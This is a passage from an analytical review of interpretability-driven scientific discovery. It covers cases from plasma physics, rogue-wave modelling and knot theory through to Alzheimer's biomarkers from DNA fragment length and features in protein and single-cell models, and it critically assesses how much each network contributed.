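The more important result is that a particle's charge depends on its mass differently than the usual theory predicts. In that theory, charge is proportional to diameter, and therefore to mass to the power of 1/3. Yu and colleagues measured powers from 0.30 to 0.80, and the power increased with gas pressure. A particle with twice the diameter of another has eight times the mass, so the usual theory gives it twice the charge, while a power of 0.80 gives it more than five times as much. Collisions between ions and gas atoms, which the theory ignores, wouldn't explain the increase, because they should lower the power. Yu and colleagues don't explain the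 discrepancy.

They also found that the screening length depends on the size of the particles, although physicists usually treat it as a property of the plasma alone. It was almost three times as long for one pair of particles as for another. This result is less novel, because an earlier experiment had reported that the screening length increases with particle size. It is also harder to interpret, because the standard formula leaves out the wakes and doesn't fit the forces exactly.

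Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated particles that did obey the usual assumptions. It recovered the charges correctly, so the method probably did not create the unexpected powers. But the simulated wakes made the inferred screening length 35% shorter, which is another reason to treat that result with more caution.

Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026) describes the study as one of relatively few uses of AI to discover physical laws. The word "law" somewhat overstates the result, since nobody yet has an equation for how the power relating charge to mass depends on pressure. But the study did find a new relationship between known variables, because it showed that the way charge depends on mass changes with pressure. A physical check supports this finding, which contradicts an existing theory.

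### The risk of rogue waves

*Machine-Guided Discovery of a Real-World Rogue Wave Model* (Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum, 2023) extracted a complete equation from real measurements. A rogue wave is more than twice the significant wave height, a standard measure of how rough the sea is. The data came from 158 buoys off the coasts of the United States and its territories and included over 100,000 rogue waves.

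Häfner and colleagues started by drawing a diagram of the causes that oceanographers had proposed, and gave the networks only quantities from that diagram. They also restricted which quantities could interact, and trained 24 networks on different selections of them. They then compared the accuracy and stability of the networks' predictions. To test stability, they retrained each network on particular conditions, such as winter or shallow water, and measured how much its predictions changed. A relationship that reflects a real cause should hold in all conditions, while a coincidence in the data may not. More complex networks predicted better but were less stable, so the researchers chose a compromise with five inputs.

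Symbolic regression on this network gave the probability that a wave is a rogue wave:

P = exp[ −12 + 3.8r − ½ log σ + 66ε² − √ε − 0.23ε/(Dw) ]

The inputs are the correlation between crest and trough heights (r), the spread of wave directions in radians (σ), wave steepness (ε), water depth relative to wavelength (D), and a measure of the range of wave frequencies (w). Raising r from 0.6 to 0.9 roughly triples the risk.

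When r is close to 1, an existing theory gives approximately −12 + 4r, so the first two terms are a rediscovery and a useful check on the method. The term for the spread of directions matches no existing quantitative theory. In the other terms, steepness increases the risk in deep water and reduces it in very shallow water, probably because steep waves break there. Häfner and colleagues warn that −√ε might reflect breaking waves or an artefact of the sensors.

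In data from buoys not used for training, the equation predicted rogue waves better than existing theories in every condition except one kind of shallow-water sea. The network was slightly better than the equation in all conditions, so the equation captures most but not all of what the network learned.

People supplied all five inputs, so the network could not have revealed a new variable, but it showed how to combine them. The European weather centre's rogue-wave forecast uses similar inputs in a different combination, and a network restricted to that combination performed poorly.

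### Networks made of curves

The networks in these studies are easier to read because researchers divided them into parts with separate jobs, but each part is still an ordinary network. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, is designed to be readable throughout. It is based on a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be written using only addition and functions of one variable:

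f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ Φq( Σ φq,p(xp) )

The inner sum runs over the inputs, indexed by p, and the outer sum runs over q from 1 to 2n + 1. Each link in a KAN has its own curve instead of a weight. Training adjusts the shape of each curve, and the units only add up the results. An analyst can plot every curve, match it to a familiar function such as a sine or a square, and write out the whole network as a formula.

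The formula may still be hard to recognise. In one example in *KAN 2.0* (2024), a network learned to multiply two numbers, x and y. Because its units could only add, it used this identity:

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

This is correct, but few people would see multiplication in a diagram of the network, so the developers added units that multiply. The network then used a single multiplication.

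*KAN 2.0* also describes tests on known laws of physics. For a pendulum, one curve matched the cosine in the textbook formula for potential energy. For a particle moving close to the speed of light, the program failed to identify the formula for kinetic energy, which applies one function to the result of another, because it searched only for simple functions. The researchers got around this by assuming that the first function was a square, which was easier to guess because they knew the answer.

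### Finding the quantity behind a yes/no answer

Sometimes it is hard to tell from a network's output which quantity the output depends on. Suppose a network is trained to classify points by whether they lie outside a circle of radius 1. It could calculate g = x² + y² and check whether the result is greater than 1, but it could also use g³ or any other function that increases with g. A formula fitted to the network's output would have to reproduce whichever function the network used, as well as g itself.

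Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients*, avoids this problem by looking at how the output changes. Let f be the network's output before the final step that turns it into a probability, and φ the arbitrary function, so that f = φ(g). The gradient, written ∇, lists how quickly a function changes with each input. By the chain rule:

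∇f = φ′(g) × ∇g

As long as the arbitrary function always increases, it changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. At the point (3, 4), the gradient of g is (6, 8) and the gradient of g³ is (11,250, 15,000). Both point in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Wetzel therefore searches for a formula whose gradients point the same way as the network's across the data.

Comparing gradient directions cannot distinguish x² + y² from its square root, because their gradients point in the same direction. The analyst learns that the decision depends on distance from the centre, and the search program's bias toward simple formulas determines which formula expresses that dependence.

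### Choosing among formulas that fit

That ambiguity is harmless, but it raises a more serious objection. Many formulas may fit a network about equally well, so the published formula may reflect the search program's preference for short formulas more than anything about the world. *KAN* (2024) openly presents a range of formulas that trade simplicity against accuracy.

Cranmer and colleagues chose their formulas with an explicit rule. Going up their list from simple to complex, they picked the formula with the largest fall in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity. Their list for one simulated system, with an inverse-square force in two dimensions, includes these four formulas for the message (m₂ is the other particle's mass):

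| Formula | Complexity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| −184Δy/r² | 8 | 914 |
| −142m₂Δy/r³ | 12 | 160 |
| (3.61 + 20.9Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 18 | 42 |
| (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 20 | 18 |

The logarithm of the error falls by 0.44 per unit of complexity from the first formula to the second, and by 0.42 from the third to the fourth. The rule therefore narrowly favours the second formula, although its error is almost nine times the fourth's and it leaves out the horizontal part of the force. The choice doesn't matter much here because both formulas describe an inverse-square force, but if the law were unknown, a slightly different way of counting complexity could change the published result.

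People influenced the choice of equation more directly in the rogue-wave study. Häfner and colleagues selected it by hand, requiring it to include all five inputs and at least two terms with steepness. They also chose the allowed operations to favor equations that look like existing theories, which is part of why the result resembles wave theory.

Their term for the spread of directions, −½ log σ, grows without limit as the spread approaches zero, which would eventually make the probability greater than 1. Häfner and colleagues suggest (1 − σ)/(1 + σ) as a possible replacement, which never exceeds 1 and differs from the original by only about 5% for spreads between 20° and 90°. The buoys recorded no seas with a spread much below 0.2 radians, or about 11°, so the data cannot be used to determine which term is right for very small spreads.

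Defenders of short formulas can reply that a formula that fits only by chance should fail on cases unlike those used to find it. Cranmer and colleagues tested this by repeating the whole procedure without the densest 20% of halos. They obtained a formula of the same form and compared its errors with those of the newly trained network.

| | Error on halos used for training | Error on the densest halos |
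|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on familiar halos but much more accurate on the densest ones. This is good evidence that its form isn't a quirk of the halos used to find it. However, Cranmer and colleagues compared the formula only with the network. They don't report how the handmade formula did on the same halos, so a different short formula might have done as well.

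The result also makes it less clear that the knowledge came from the network. Like the simple rules that outperformed a network on extreme breast-cancer cases, the formula could do better than the network only by making different predictions, so its success on the densest halos came partly from its simplicity.

Cranmer and colleagues justify preferring simple equations by noting that short equations have described the physical world remarkably well. This argument is more convincing for a force between two particles than for the surroundings of a halo, which formed through billions of years of clustering.

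For rogue waves, the test on new buoys rules out a formula that fits only the original locations. It can't rule out an error that all the buoys share, so −√ε could pass even if it were an artifact of the sensors. Measurements with a different instrument could show whether it is, and experiments in a wave tank, where researchers can make very narrow seas, could distinguish between the two terms for direction.

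## Conjectures in mathematics found by inspecting networks

New measurements could strengthen or weaken the case for the rogue-wave equation but could never settle it for every sea, whereas a mathematical relationship can be proved for every case or refuted by a single counterexample. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) trained networks on two problems in pure mathematics, used attribution to see which inputs mattered, and proved a theorem in each area. The team came from the AI company DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney.

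### A knot's signature and its geometry

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Two loops are the same knot if one can be moved into the shape of the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart by their invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is moved. One invariant is the signature, an even whole number that may be negative. It can be calculated from any surface whose edge is the knot, like a soap film on a loop of wire.

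Other invariants come from geometry. For most knots, the space around the knot has exactly one natural "hyperbolic" geometry, so its volume and the lengths measured in it are invariants. Mathematicians can thicken the knot into a tube until the tube touches itself, then cut the tube's surface open and unroll it into a flat parallelogram. One side, the longitude, runs once along the knot and has length λ. The other side, the meridian, runs once around the tube. The meridian is usually not at right angles to the longitude, so describing it takes two numbers: its extent a along the longitude and its extent b perpendicular to the longitude. Together they form the complex number μ = a + bi.

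The signature and the hyperbolic measurements belong to different branches of mathematics, and nobody had known that they were related.

### From a prediction to a theorem

Davies and colleagues suspected a link between the two kinds of invariant. They used standard software to calculate invariants for about 2.7 million knots, and trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. The network was right on 78% of the knots withheld from training, compared with a baseline of 25%. Every wrong prediction was the next even number above or below the correct signature.

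To find out which measurements mattered, they calculated how much the network's error, L, changed when each input, xᵢ, changed slightly:

importance of input i = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

The inputs λ, a and b stood out. A new network given only these three predicted the signature as well as the original did.

The mathematicians then had to work out what the three numbers had to do with the signature. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, describe starting from a plot of the signature against a, coloured by λ, which showed a clear but curved pattern. This led them to define a new quantity, the natural slope. Start anywhere on the meridian and walk straight ahead at right angles to it. The walk runs along the knot and eventually comes back to the meridian. If the parallelogram is a rectangle, it comes back to its starting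 point. Otherwise, the walk has covered one longitude minus some number of meridians, and that number is the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λa / (a² + b²)

Re means the real part of a complex number. The signature is roughly half the slope, as in these two knots:

| Knot | λ | μ | Slope | Half the slope | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6₁ (the stevedore knot) | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02i | 1.83 | 0.91 | 0 |
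| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51i | −18.61 | −9.30 | −8 |

Rounding half the slope to the nearest even number gives the right signature for the first knot and −10 for the second, which is off by 2. A linear model that used only the slope was right 78% of the time, the same as the network.

Their initial conjecture was that the volume of the space around the knot limits the gap between the two quantities. With σ for the signature and c₁ and c₂ for constants:

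|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

This conjecture is false, although several large datasets supported it. The team built almost 36,000 knots from repetitive braids to look for counterexamples and found some. The companion paper explains why the conjecture fails. When three strands of a knot run side by side in the same direction, each full twist added to them lowers the slope by about 9 but lowers 2σ by only about 8, so the gap grows by about 1 per twist. The volume stays below a fixed limit, so with enough twists the gap exceeds any bound based on volume alone. Random knots rarely contain long runs of identical twists, which is probably why the first datasets supported the conjecture.

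Heavy twisting also creates a very short loop in the surrounding space. The injectivity radius, which is roughly half the length of the shortest such loop, registers this. The theorem that they finally proved includes it. There is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot:

|2σ − slope| < c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

The data show that c must be at least 0.234, and the team suspects that 0.3 is enough. The proof, which does not use the network, constructs a surface that has the knot as its edge and winds around the tube about as often as the slope indicates. The volume and injectivity radius limit how complicated this surface can be, and an older theorem gives the signature from the surface.

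| Step | Done by |
|---|---|
| Choose the signature and the geometric measurements to compare | Mathematicians |
| Calculate them for millions of knots | Conventional software |
| Test whether the measurements predict the signature | Network |
| Rank the measurements | Attribution applied to the network |
| Combine three of them into the natural slope | Mathematicians |
| State the first conjecture | Mathematicians |
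| Find counterexamples | Mathematicians, with conventional software |
| Revise the conjecture and prove it | Mathematicians |

The network may also have helped with the revision, because the injectivity radius was among the next most important inputs in the attribution.

### Permutations and their polynomials

The other problem concerns permutations, the rearrangements that the group-multiplication networks learned to combine. Each suitable pair of permutations has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which contains information about symmetry and is hard work to calculate. The pair also has a Bruhat graph, a network of arrows that leads from one permutation to the other through all those in between. In the 1980s, Lusztig and Dyer independently proposed the combinatorial invariance conjecture, that the shape of the graph determines the polynomial even with every label removed. These graphs are hard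 to develop a feel for because they can be huge. For permutations of nine objects, the largest has 362,880 points.

Davies and colleagues trained a graph network on unlabelled graphs, and it predicted the polynomials' coefficients fairly well. It became much more accurate when they gave it a particular part of each graph that earlier research had suggested. They then used gradients to select the 1% of points that affected the predictions most, and looked at the arrows between them. Each arrow stands for a swap of two items, and swaps involving the first or last item were more common than expected. The network had never received the labels that identify these swaps, and the mathematicians had not anticipated the result.

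It led them to split each graph into a hypercube (the many-dimensional version of a cube) and a graph for permutations of one fewer object. They proved that every graph has one such split from which a formula gives the polynomial. But recognising that split requires the labels, so the theorem doesn't prove combinatorial invariance for permutations. They conjectured that the formula works for any hypercube split, which would prove it. They confirmed that this new conjecture holds for about 3 million graphs and more than 130,000 larger ones.

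According to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz*, the idea generated a lot of excitement among other mathematicians, and in 2026 Gaetz and two colleagues proved invariance for one coefficient of the polynomial, partly by extending other researchers' ideas. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) proved a related hypercube conjecture for one class of splits. Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026) note in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* that in October 2026 OpenAI released a manuscript, written by an internal model, that addresses the whole invariance conjecture. A proof of invariance doesn't by itself show that every hypercube split gives the right polynomial, so the formula that came from studying the network still needs a separate proof.

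### Whether simpler statistics would have served

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that the Nature paper overstated the network's contribution. *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (Davis, 2021) divides the knot project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two of them, though it lists training the network separately, so three would be fairer. In his view, the network showed only that three measurements largely predict the signature, and did not provide the form of the relationship. He thought conventional statistics would have been more suitable than a network with 200,000 weights, since there were about a dozen inputs, three of them relevant, and millions of examples.

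Davis accepts that this objection doesn't apply to the permutations, where the inputs are enormous and the relationship is complex. He still considers the method an addition to experimental mathematics, which has used computers to find patterns for decades. He also asks how many ways of presenting the graphs the team tried before one worked, and he rejects the phrase "guiding intuition". To him, an intuitive grasp of a concept means that it makes sense to someone, and a report that certain features predict the answer 78% of the time doesn't provide that.

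Davis did not run the simpler analysis, but it would probably have worked for the knots. In the formula for the slope, λ and a² + b² are always positive, so the slope has the same sign as a. Plotting the signature against each measurement should therefore have revealed a pattern for a. But a standard table of knots lists a without its sign, so anyone relying on the table would miss much of the pattern.

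Nobody on the team seems to have answered Davis directly. The closest thing to a reply is Williamson's *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023). Williamson, who worked on the permutations, advises mathematicians to consider deep learning when a problem is difficult because it has very many inputs, and when small changes to the inputs don't usually change the answer. The knot problem, with a dozen inputs, doesn't meet the first condition, so his criteria support Davis on the knots and the team on the permutations. The Nature paper makes a similar distinction when it says that older methods could have rediscovered Euler's formula for solids with flat faces (faces = edges − vertices + 2), which it uses as an illustration.

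Researchers later tested Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which are made of adjustable curves, on the knot data. *KAN* reports that one with about 200 adjustable numbers predicted the signature with 81.6% accuracy, better than the original network. Soon afterwards, a group at Georgia Tech found that an ordinary network with 60 weights reached 80%. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, would need about 250 weights to sort knots into 14 possible signatures using 17 measurements.

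These results support Davis's claim that the problem didn't need a large network. The experiments didn't test conventional statistics directly, and the researchers who ran them already knew there was a relationship to find. But a model with 60 weights is so close to conventional statistics that the remaining disagreement is mostly about terminology.

Even so, getting from a small network to the natural slope was not automatic. The formulas that *KAN* extracted without further help were between 62.6% and 84.0% accurate, and the most accurate was a tangle of nested exponentials, sines and tangents. Only when the researchers assumed that the answer was one polynomial divided by another did they get something that resembles the slope:

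4.76λa / (3.09b + 6.05a² + 3.54b²)

This was 82.8% accurate, while the slope itself scored 83.1% in the same comparison. The human formula was therefore both simpler and slightly better.

*KAN* also searched for relationships without choosing the signature as the target. The researchers made fake knots by shuffling each measurement across the real knots, then trained 200 networks to tell real from fake. The networks fell into three groups, each relying on a different relationship. The first was the link between signature and geometry, the second was a known inequality between the injectivity radius and the length of a short loop, and the third connected the volume of the tube with λ and μ, which holds by definition. The researchers wrote that they "have not discovered anything new yet".

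*KAN* seems to misreport the third relationship. It gives the volume as λ times a, but the area of the parallelogram is λ times b, and the volume is half of that. For the knot 12a52, λ times a is negative, and a volume can't be negative. The definition of the volume is enough to reveal the error here, but the example shows that people can still misread a network designed to be readable, or mislabel its inputs.

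### What the proof makes up for

The knot theorem clearly meets three of the five conditions. It is true, since it has been proved. People can understand it, since the slope has a simple geometric meaning. It is also new at the most demanding grade, since nobody had connected the slope with the signature before. But the network only indicated the quantities that the mathematicians used to define the slope.

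The case for containment is weaker. The network must have held some link between the geometry and the signature, or it couldn't have predicted so well, but we don't know whether it calculated anything like the slope. Davies and colleagues argue that the slope captures everything the network had learned about the signature, because both are right 78% of the time. But equal accuracy doesn't show that the two give the same answer for each knot, and the paper doesn't report how often they do.

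It is also uncertain whether the explanation is faithful to the original network. Training a new network on three inputs shows a fact about knots, that those inputs are enough to predict the signature, but not that the original network relied on them in the same way. *KAN* reports that the original attribution ranked b as the most important input, while its own networks ranked a first, and that a alone gave 65.0% accuracy compared with 43.8% for b. The rankings measure different things, so they could both be correct. But a mathematician who took the original ranking to mean that b was the best single predictor would have been misled, because b is always positive and can't show the signature's sign.

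None of this casts doubt on the theorem. If the attribution had picked three irrelevant measurements, the mathematicians would have looked for a pattern, failed to find one and lost some time. If it had led them to a plausible but false conjecture, they would have been unable to prove it and might have found a counterexample. This happened with their first conjecture, which fit millions of examples until they disproved it by building knots designed to violate it. A doctor can't create patients to test a formula in this way, so if the formula failed only for a rare kind of patient, the failure might go unnoticed until it harmed someone.

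A proof also makes up for gaps in the data. The software failed to calculate the injectivity radius for 5.2% of the knots with up to 16 crossings, but the theorem covers those knots too. If a medical study were missing 5% of its patients, researchers would have to ask whether those patients differed from the rest.

Proving a conjecture does not reveal the relationships that attribution missed. If attribution gives a low score to an input that matters, the mathematicians may never consider it and would have no sign that they had missed a theorem. A proof also establishes nothing about the network, so a true theorem is not evidence that the extraction was faithful. The knot result is strong evidence that inspecting a network can lead to new knowledge, but much weaker evidence that the same attribution method could be trusted in a field where the extracted relationship cannot be checked by proof.

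### Conjecturing by machine

False conjectures do little harm in mathematics, so researchers can generate many. *PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) automates the process with a language model that trains small models, interprets them, proposes conjectures and searches for counterexamples. The researchers applied it to five problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

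The small models mostly pointed to known results. For example, models trained to predict when certain coefficients are zero relied on the largest parts of the objects involved, which led PatternMiner to a known inequality. A counterexample then refuted its attempt to extend the inequality to the two largest parts. PatternMiner also proved several new theorems, but Zeng and colleagues attribute these mainly to calculation, algebra and searching for difficult examples. In one important case, people had to redirect the search.

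One of their experiments does test whether looking inside a network adds anything to studying its predictions. They trained a network to choose a swap in a permutation that would make a certain count positive, and asked two agents to write a general rule for choosing the swap. Both agents saw the same predictions, but one also saw how the predictions changed when part of the network's activations for one example was replaced with the corresponding part for another. The rule from the agent that saw only predictions worked for both examples in 174 of 249 new pairs, and the other agent's rule worked for both in 214.

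That is an improvement from 70% to 86%, though it comes from a single comparison between two agents. Other ways of inspecting the network were less useful. In the same investigation, features from a sparse autoencoder scored 0.9854 on a scale where 1 is perfect, almost the same as random combinations of the same activations, which scored 0.9855.

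## Features found inside biological and medical models

In mathematics, a proof can confirm a relationship even if its extraction from a network was doubtful, but biologists and doctors have to test an extracted relationship on cells, animals or people. In January 2026, Prima Mente and Goodfire, a company that makes tools for inspecting networks, reported a relationship that still needs such tests. Prima Mente had built a neural network called Pleiades and used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA in the blood. Goodfire concluded that the network relied mainly on the lengths of the DNA fragments. Goodfire's promotional page, *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data that can then be adapted to particular tasks).

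### How Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. In a living cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, with about 147 letters of DNA on each spool and a short link between spools. Enzymes cut the exposed links more easily than the wound parts, so the most common fragment is about 167 letters long, enough for one spool and part of a link. The fragments also carry methylation, a pattern of small chemical tags that affects which genes are active and differs between cell types.

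The Pleiades model was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, each representing either a letter or a methylation tag. It was trained first to predict the next token and then to reconstruct fragments. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* (2026) describes versions with 90 million, 600 million and 7 billion weights, and reports that larger versions did better on every genome-annotation task. Goodfire studied the 7-billion-weight version.

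To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente's researchers added a second network to Pleiades and trained it on diagnoses. They had more than 30 billion fragments from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease. People with and without it were similar in age and sex. The researchers used only fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between the cell types that matter in Alzheimer's. Pleiades turns each fragment into a list of numbers. The second network combines these lists into one for each region, then combines the regional lists into one for the whole person, which it uses to predict the diagnosis.

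### Nine features and eleven measurements

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) starts with probes trained on the activations in Pleiades' last layer. The probes recovered a DNA fragment's length and methylation accurately but were less accurate at identifying which part of the genome it came from.

To find out which of these signals the disease classifier uses, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and scored its features by gradient attribution. Nine features accounted for most of the classification, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

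The attribution scores are the important evidence here, because features for length mean little by themselves. Even an untrained network would probably produce activations that vary with the length of its input, and Heap and colleagues found easily labelled features in randomised language models too. But the scores are only estimates. Goodfire doesn't describe a more direct test, such as trimming the fragments or altering the nine features to see whether the predicted diagnosis changes.

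The researchers also plotted how the activations vary with length. In three dimensions, the activations form a smooth, U-shaped curve that bends more sharply at some lengths than others. Goodfire connects these variations with known biology, but its account is inconsistent. The results section describes the curvature near 167 letters as a minimum, while the discussion section describes peaks at 147 and 167. If unusually straight stretches and unusually sharp bends both count as matches, a match with a known length is more likely to be a coincidence.

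Finally, they built a simple classifier. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of fragments in certain size ranges, for each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They resampled the training group at random 100 times, picked out the informative candidates in each sample, and kept the 11 that were picked in at least 90 samples. The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 11 measurements by a weight and turns the total into a probability. The most common measure among the 11 was the share of fragments too short to cover a whole spool.

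The classifier depends on which regions have short fragments compared with other regions in the same person, so it does not show that people with Alzheimer's have shorter fragments overall. Within each person, the researchers replaced every measurement with its rank among the 354 regions. If every fragment in a blood sample lost ten letters, the average lengths would all fall but their ranks would stay the same. Ranking was a sensible precaution because it removes any laboratory effect that shortens all fragments equally.

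How closely the classifier matches Pleiades is unknown. Goodfire describes it as a distillation of the network, but reports only how well it predicts diagnoses, not how often it agrees with the network. The 11 measurements were the ones that best separated patients from healthy people. So the researchers used Pleiades to decide what kind of quantity to try, then derived the rule from the patients' data. The knot theorem came about in a similar way, but mathematicians could prove it.

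### How well the simple classifier works

The researchers tested the classifier on 25 people from another study, the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing (OPTIMA). They differed from the training group mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. The results are given as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Pick one person with the disease and one without, both at random. AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives the first a higher score:

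AUROC = (pairs where the person with the disease scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off doctors set for a positive result, so it doesn't show how many people a test would misdiagnose in practice.

For comparison, the researchers used the same selection procedure to build classifiers from methylation and from the cell types the fragments came from.

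| What the classifier used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals are wide because each person has a large effect on the AUROC. If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of one person with the disease and one without, and each patient would be in 13 of them. A single unusual patient could then move the AUROC by up to 0.08, more than the difference between using fragment length alone and using all three kinds of measurement.

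All six intervals include an AUROC of 0.7, but the classifiers may still differ in quality. They all scored the same 25 people, so comparing their scores person by person could reveal a reliable difference even where the intervals overlap. Goodfire doesn't report that comparison. Fragment length probably predicts better than chance, since its interval starts at 0.56. The claim that it generalises better than methylation is much less certain.

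On a set of Parkinson's patients and healthy people, the combined classifier had an AUROC of 0.51 (0.41–0.62), no better than guessing. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. That may be right, but the classifier would also fail on samples from elsewhere if it had learned some peculiarity of the Oxford samples. A more informative test would use blood that one clinic had collected in the same way from people with Alzheimer's and people with Parkinson's.

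### Whether the link was new

Cancer researchers have long used fragment length. They first noticed a change in the lengths more than 25 years ago, according to *Fragmentation signatures in cancer patients resemble those of patients with vascular or autoimmune diseases* (Curtis, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers had also applied the idea to neurodegenerative disease. In *Cell-free DNA fragmentation signatures for disease state prediction in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Heuer, Hsu and colleagues (2024) analysed 192 samples from two groups of people and found shorter fragments on average in patients with ALS, a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling movement.

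Goodfire seems to have been wrong in writing that the existing literature had not tied Alzheimer's to fragment length. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a review by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) published four months earlier, describes an exploratory study that had done so. Alzheimer's patients and healthy older people had similar amounts of DNA in their blood, but the patients had significantly less of it in the peaks at about 166 and 500 letters. Goodfire's narrower statement, that nobody had applied fragment analysis to Alzheimer's systematically, may still be right.

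The specific set of 11 regional measurements was new, but it is the least well-supported part of the result because the researchers selected it from 2,478 candidates using data from at most 81 people. The general link between fragment length and Alzheimer's, which is less new, has better support.

Anyone who knew the cancer research could have tried fragment length without a network. Goodfire more or less accepts this by calling its contribution "hypothesis triage", meaning that the network helped the researchers decide which of many possible signals to test first. This was useful, since they would otherwise have started with methylation, but it is a much smaller contribution than the promotional page claims.

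Other work gives some support to the general link. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, a record in a European data archive, states that fragment patterns detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645 older people, but gives no measure of accuracy. *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases* (Adleff, Annapragada and colleagues, 2026), a related study of 1,576 people, some with neurodegenerative conditions, found changes in fragments across many diseases, but the classifier it tested in detail was for liver disease. Neither tested Goodfire's 11 measurements. Goodfire said in January 2026 that validation in larger groups was under way, but no results seem to have appeared by December.

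### Known patterns in proteins

Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. Posner and colleagues cite these models as one of the successes of sparse autoencoders in biology, because features from one such model, ESM-2, match established concepts such as binding sites (where a protein attaches to other molecules) and structural motifs. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) found up to 2,548 interpretable features in a single layer of ESM-2. These features correlated strongly with up to 143 known concepts, while the network's individual units matched at most 15.

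Almost all of this is rediscovery, because researchers identify features by comparing them with a database. Sometimes, though, a feature doesn't match the database. Simon and Zou describe a feature that responds to a short pattern called the Nudix box. It was also strongly active on one protein whose database entry did not mention the pattern, and a second database confirmed that the protein had it. Finding a known pattern in a new place is useful to anyone who relies on the first database, but it doesn't change what biologists know about the pattern.

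This kind of disagreement is also the easiest to resolve. A feature that matches nothing in any database, like an unmatched component in the nuclear networks, may not represent anything. Finding out would require altering the protein at the positions where the feature is active and measuring whether the protein's behaviour changes.

### Co-expression and regulation in single cells

Single-cell models learn from measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. Biologists would most like to extract regulation from them, meaning which genes switch others on or off. But two genes can be active together, or co-expressed, without either regulating the other, for instance because a third gene switches on both. Shutting down one gene in such a pair leaves the other unchanged, so a drug designed to act on the first would not affect the second.

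Experiments on two of these models, scGPT and Geneformer, mostly found co-expression. Kendiukhov (2026) summarises several of them in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*. In one, sparse autoencoders yielded over 107,000 interpretable features, which grouped into known biological pathways. But only 6.2% of transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, produced responses specific to the genes they regulate. Another experiment examined attention, the mechanism these networks use to relate one gene to another. The attention patterns followed co-expression, and simple calculations on single genes predicted the effects of disturbing a gene better than the patterns did. Posner and colleagues cite a separate study in which such models did no better than simple baselines at such predictions.

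The features in these experiments may well accurately reflect what the network learned, but a biologist would be wrong to conclude that one gene controls another just because the two are associated.

Kendiukhov nevertheless extracted something useful from scGPT, an algorithm that places blood cells in order of development. Blood cells start as stem cells and branch into red cells, T cells and other types. The extraction has three steps:

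1. Average certain weight matrices from scGPT's early, middle and late layers. Apply each average, A, to a cell's gene activity, x, and record how the result changes from one stage of the network to the next. This takes no training and gives 2,400 numbers:

f(x) = [ xA(early) − xA(middle) ; xA(middle) − xA(late) ]

2. Train a small "adaptor" that compresses these to 10 numbers, so that the distance between two types of cell reflects how many steps of development separate them on a chart that biologists drew up.
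3. Train a small model on the 10 numbers for each task, such as telling two types of cell apart.

Kendiukhov compared the algorithm with established methods on cells from 21 donors, none of which he had used to develop it. The first row below gives the absolute rank correlation between the predicted order and the known stages. The next two rows give AUROCs, and the last gives accuracy averaged over the stages.

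| Task | Extracted algorithm | Best established method |
|---|---|---|
| Order cells by development | 0.439 | 0.331 |
| Tell two kinds of T cell apart | 0.867 | 0.849 |
| Tell monocytes from macrophages | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Identify the stage of development | 0.552 | 0.567 |

The lead in ordering cells is large and statistically secure, but part of it may come from the biologists' chart of stages. The adaptor learned from that chart, and the test scored every method against stages from the same chart. Some competitors, such as one that finds the directions in which gene activity varies most, never had access to it.

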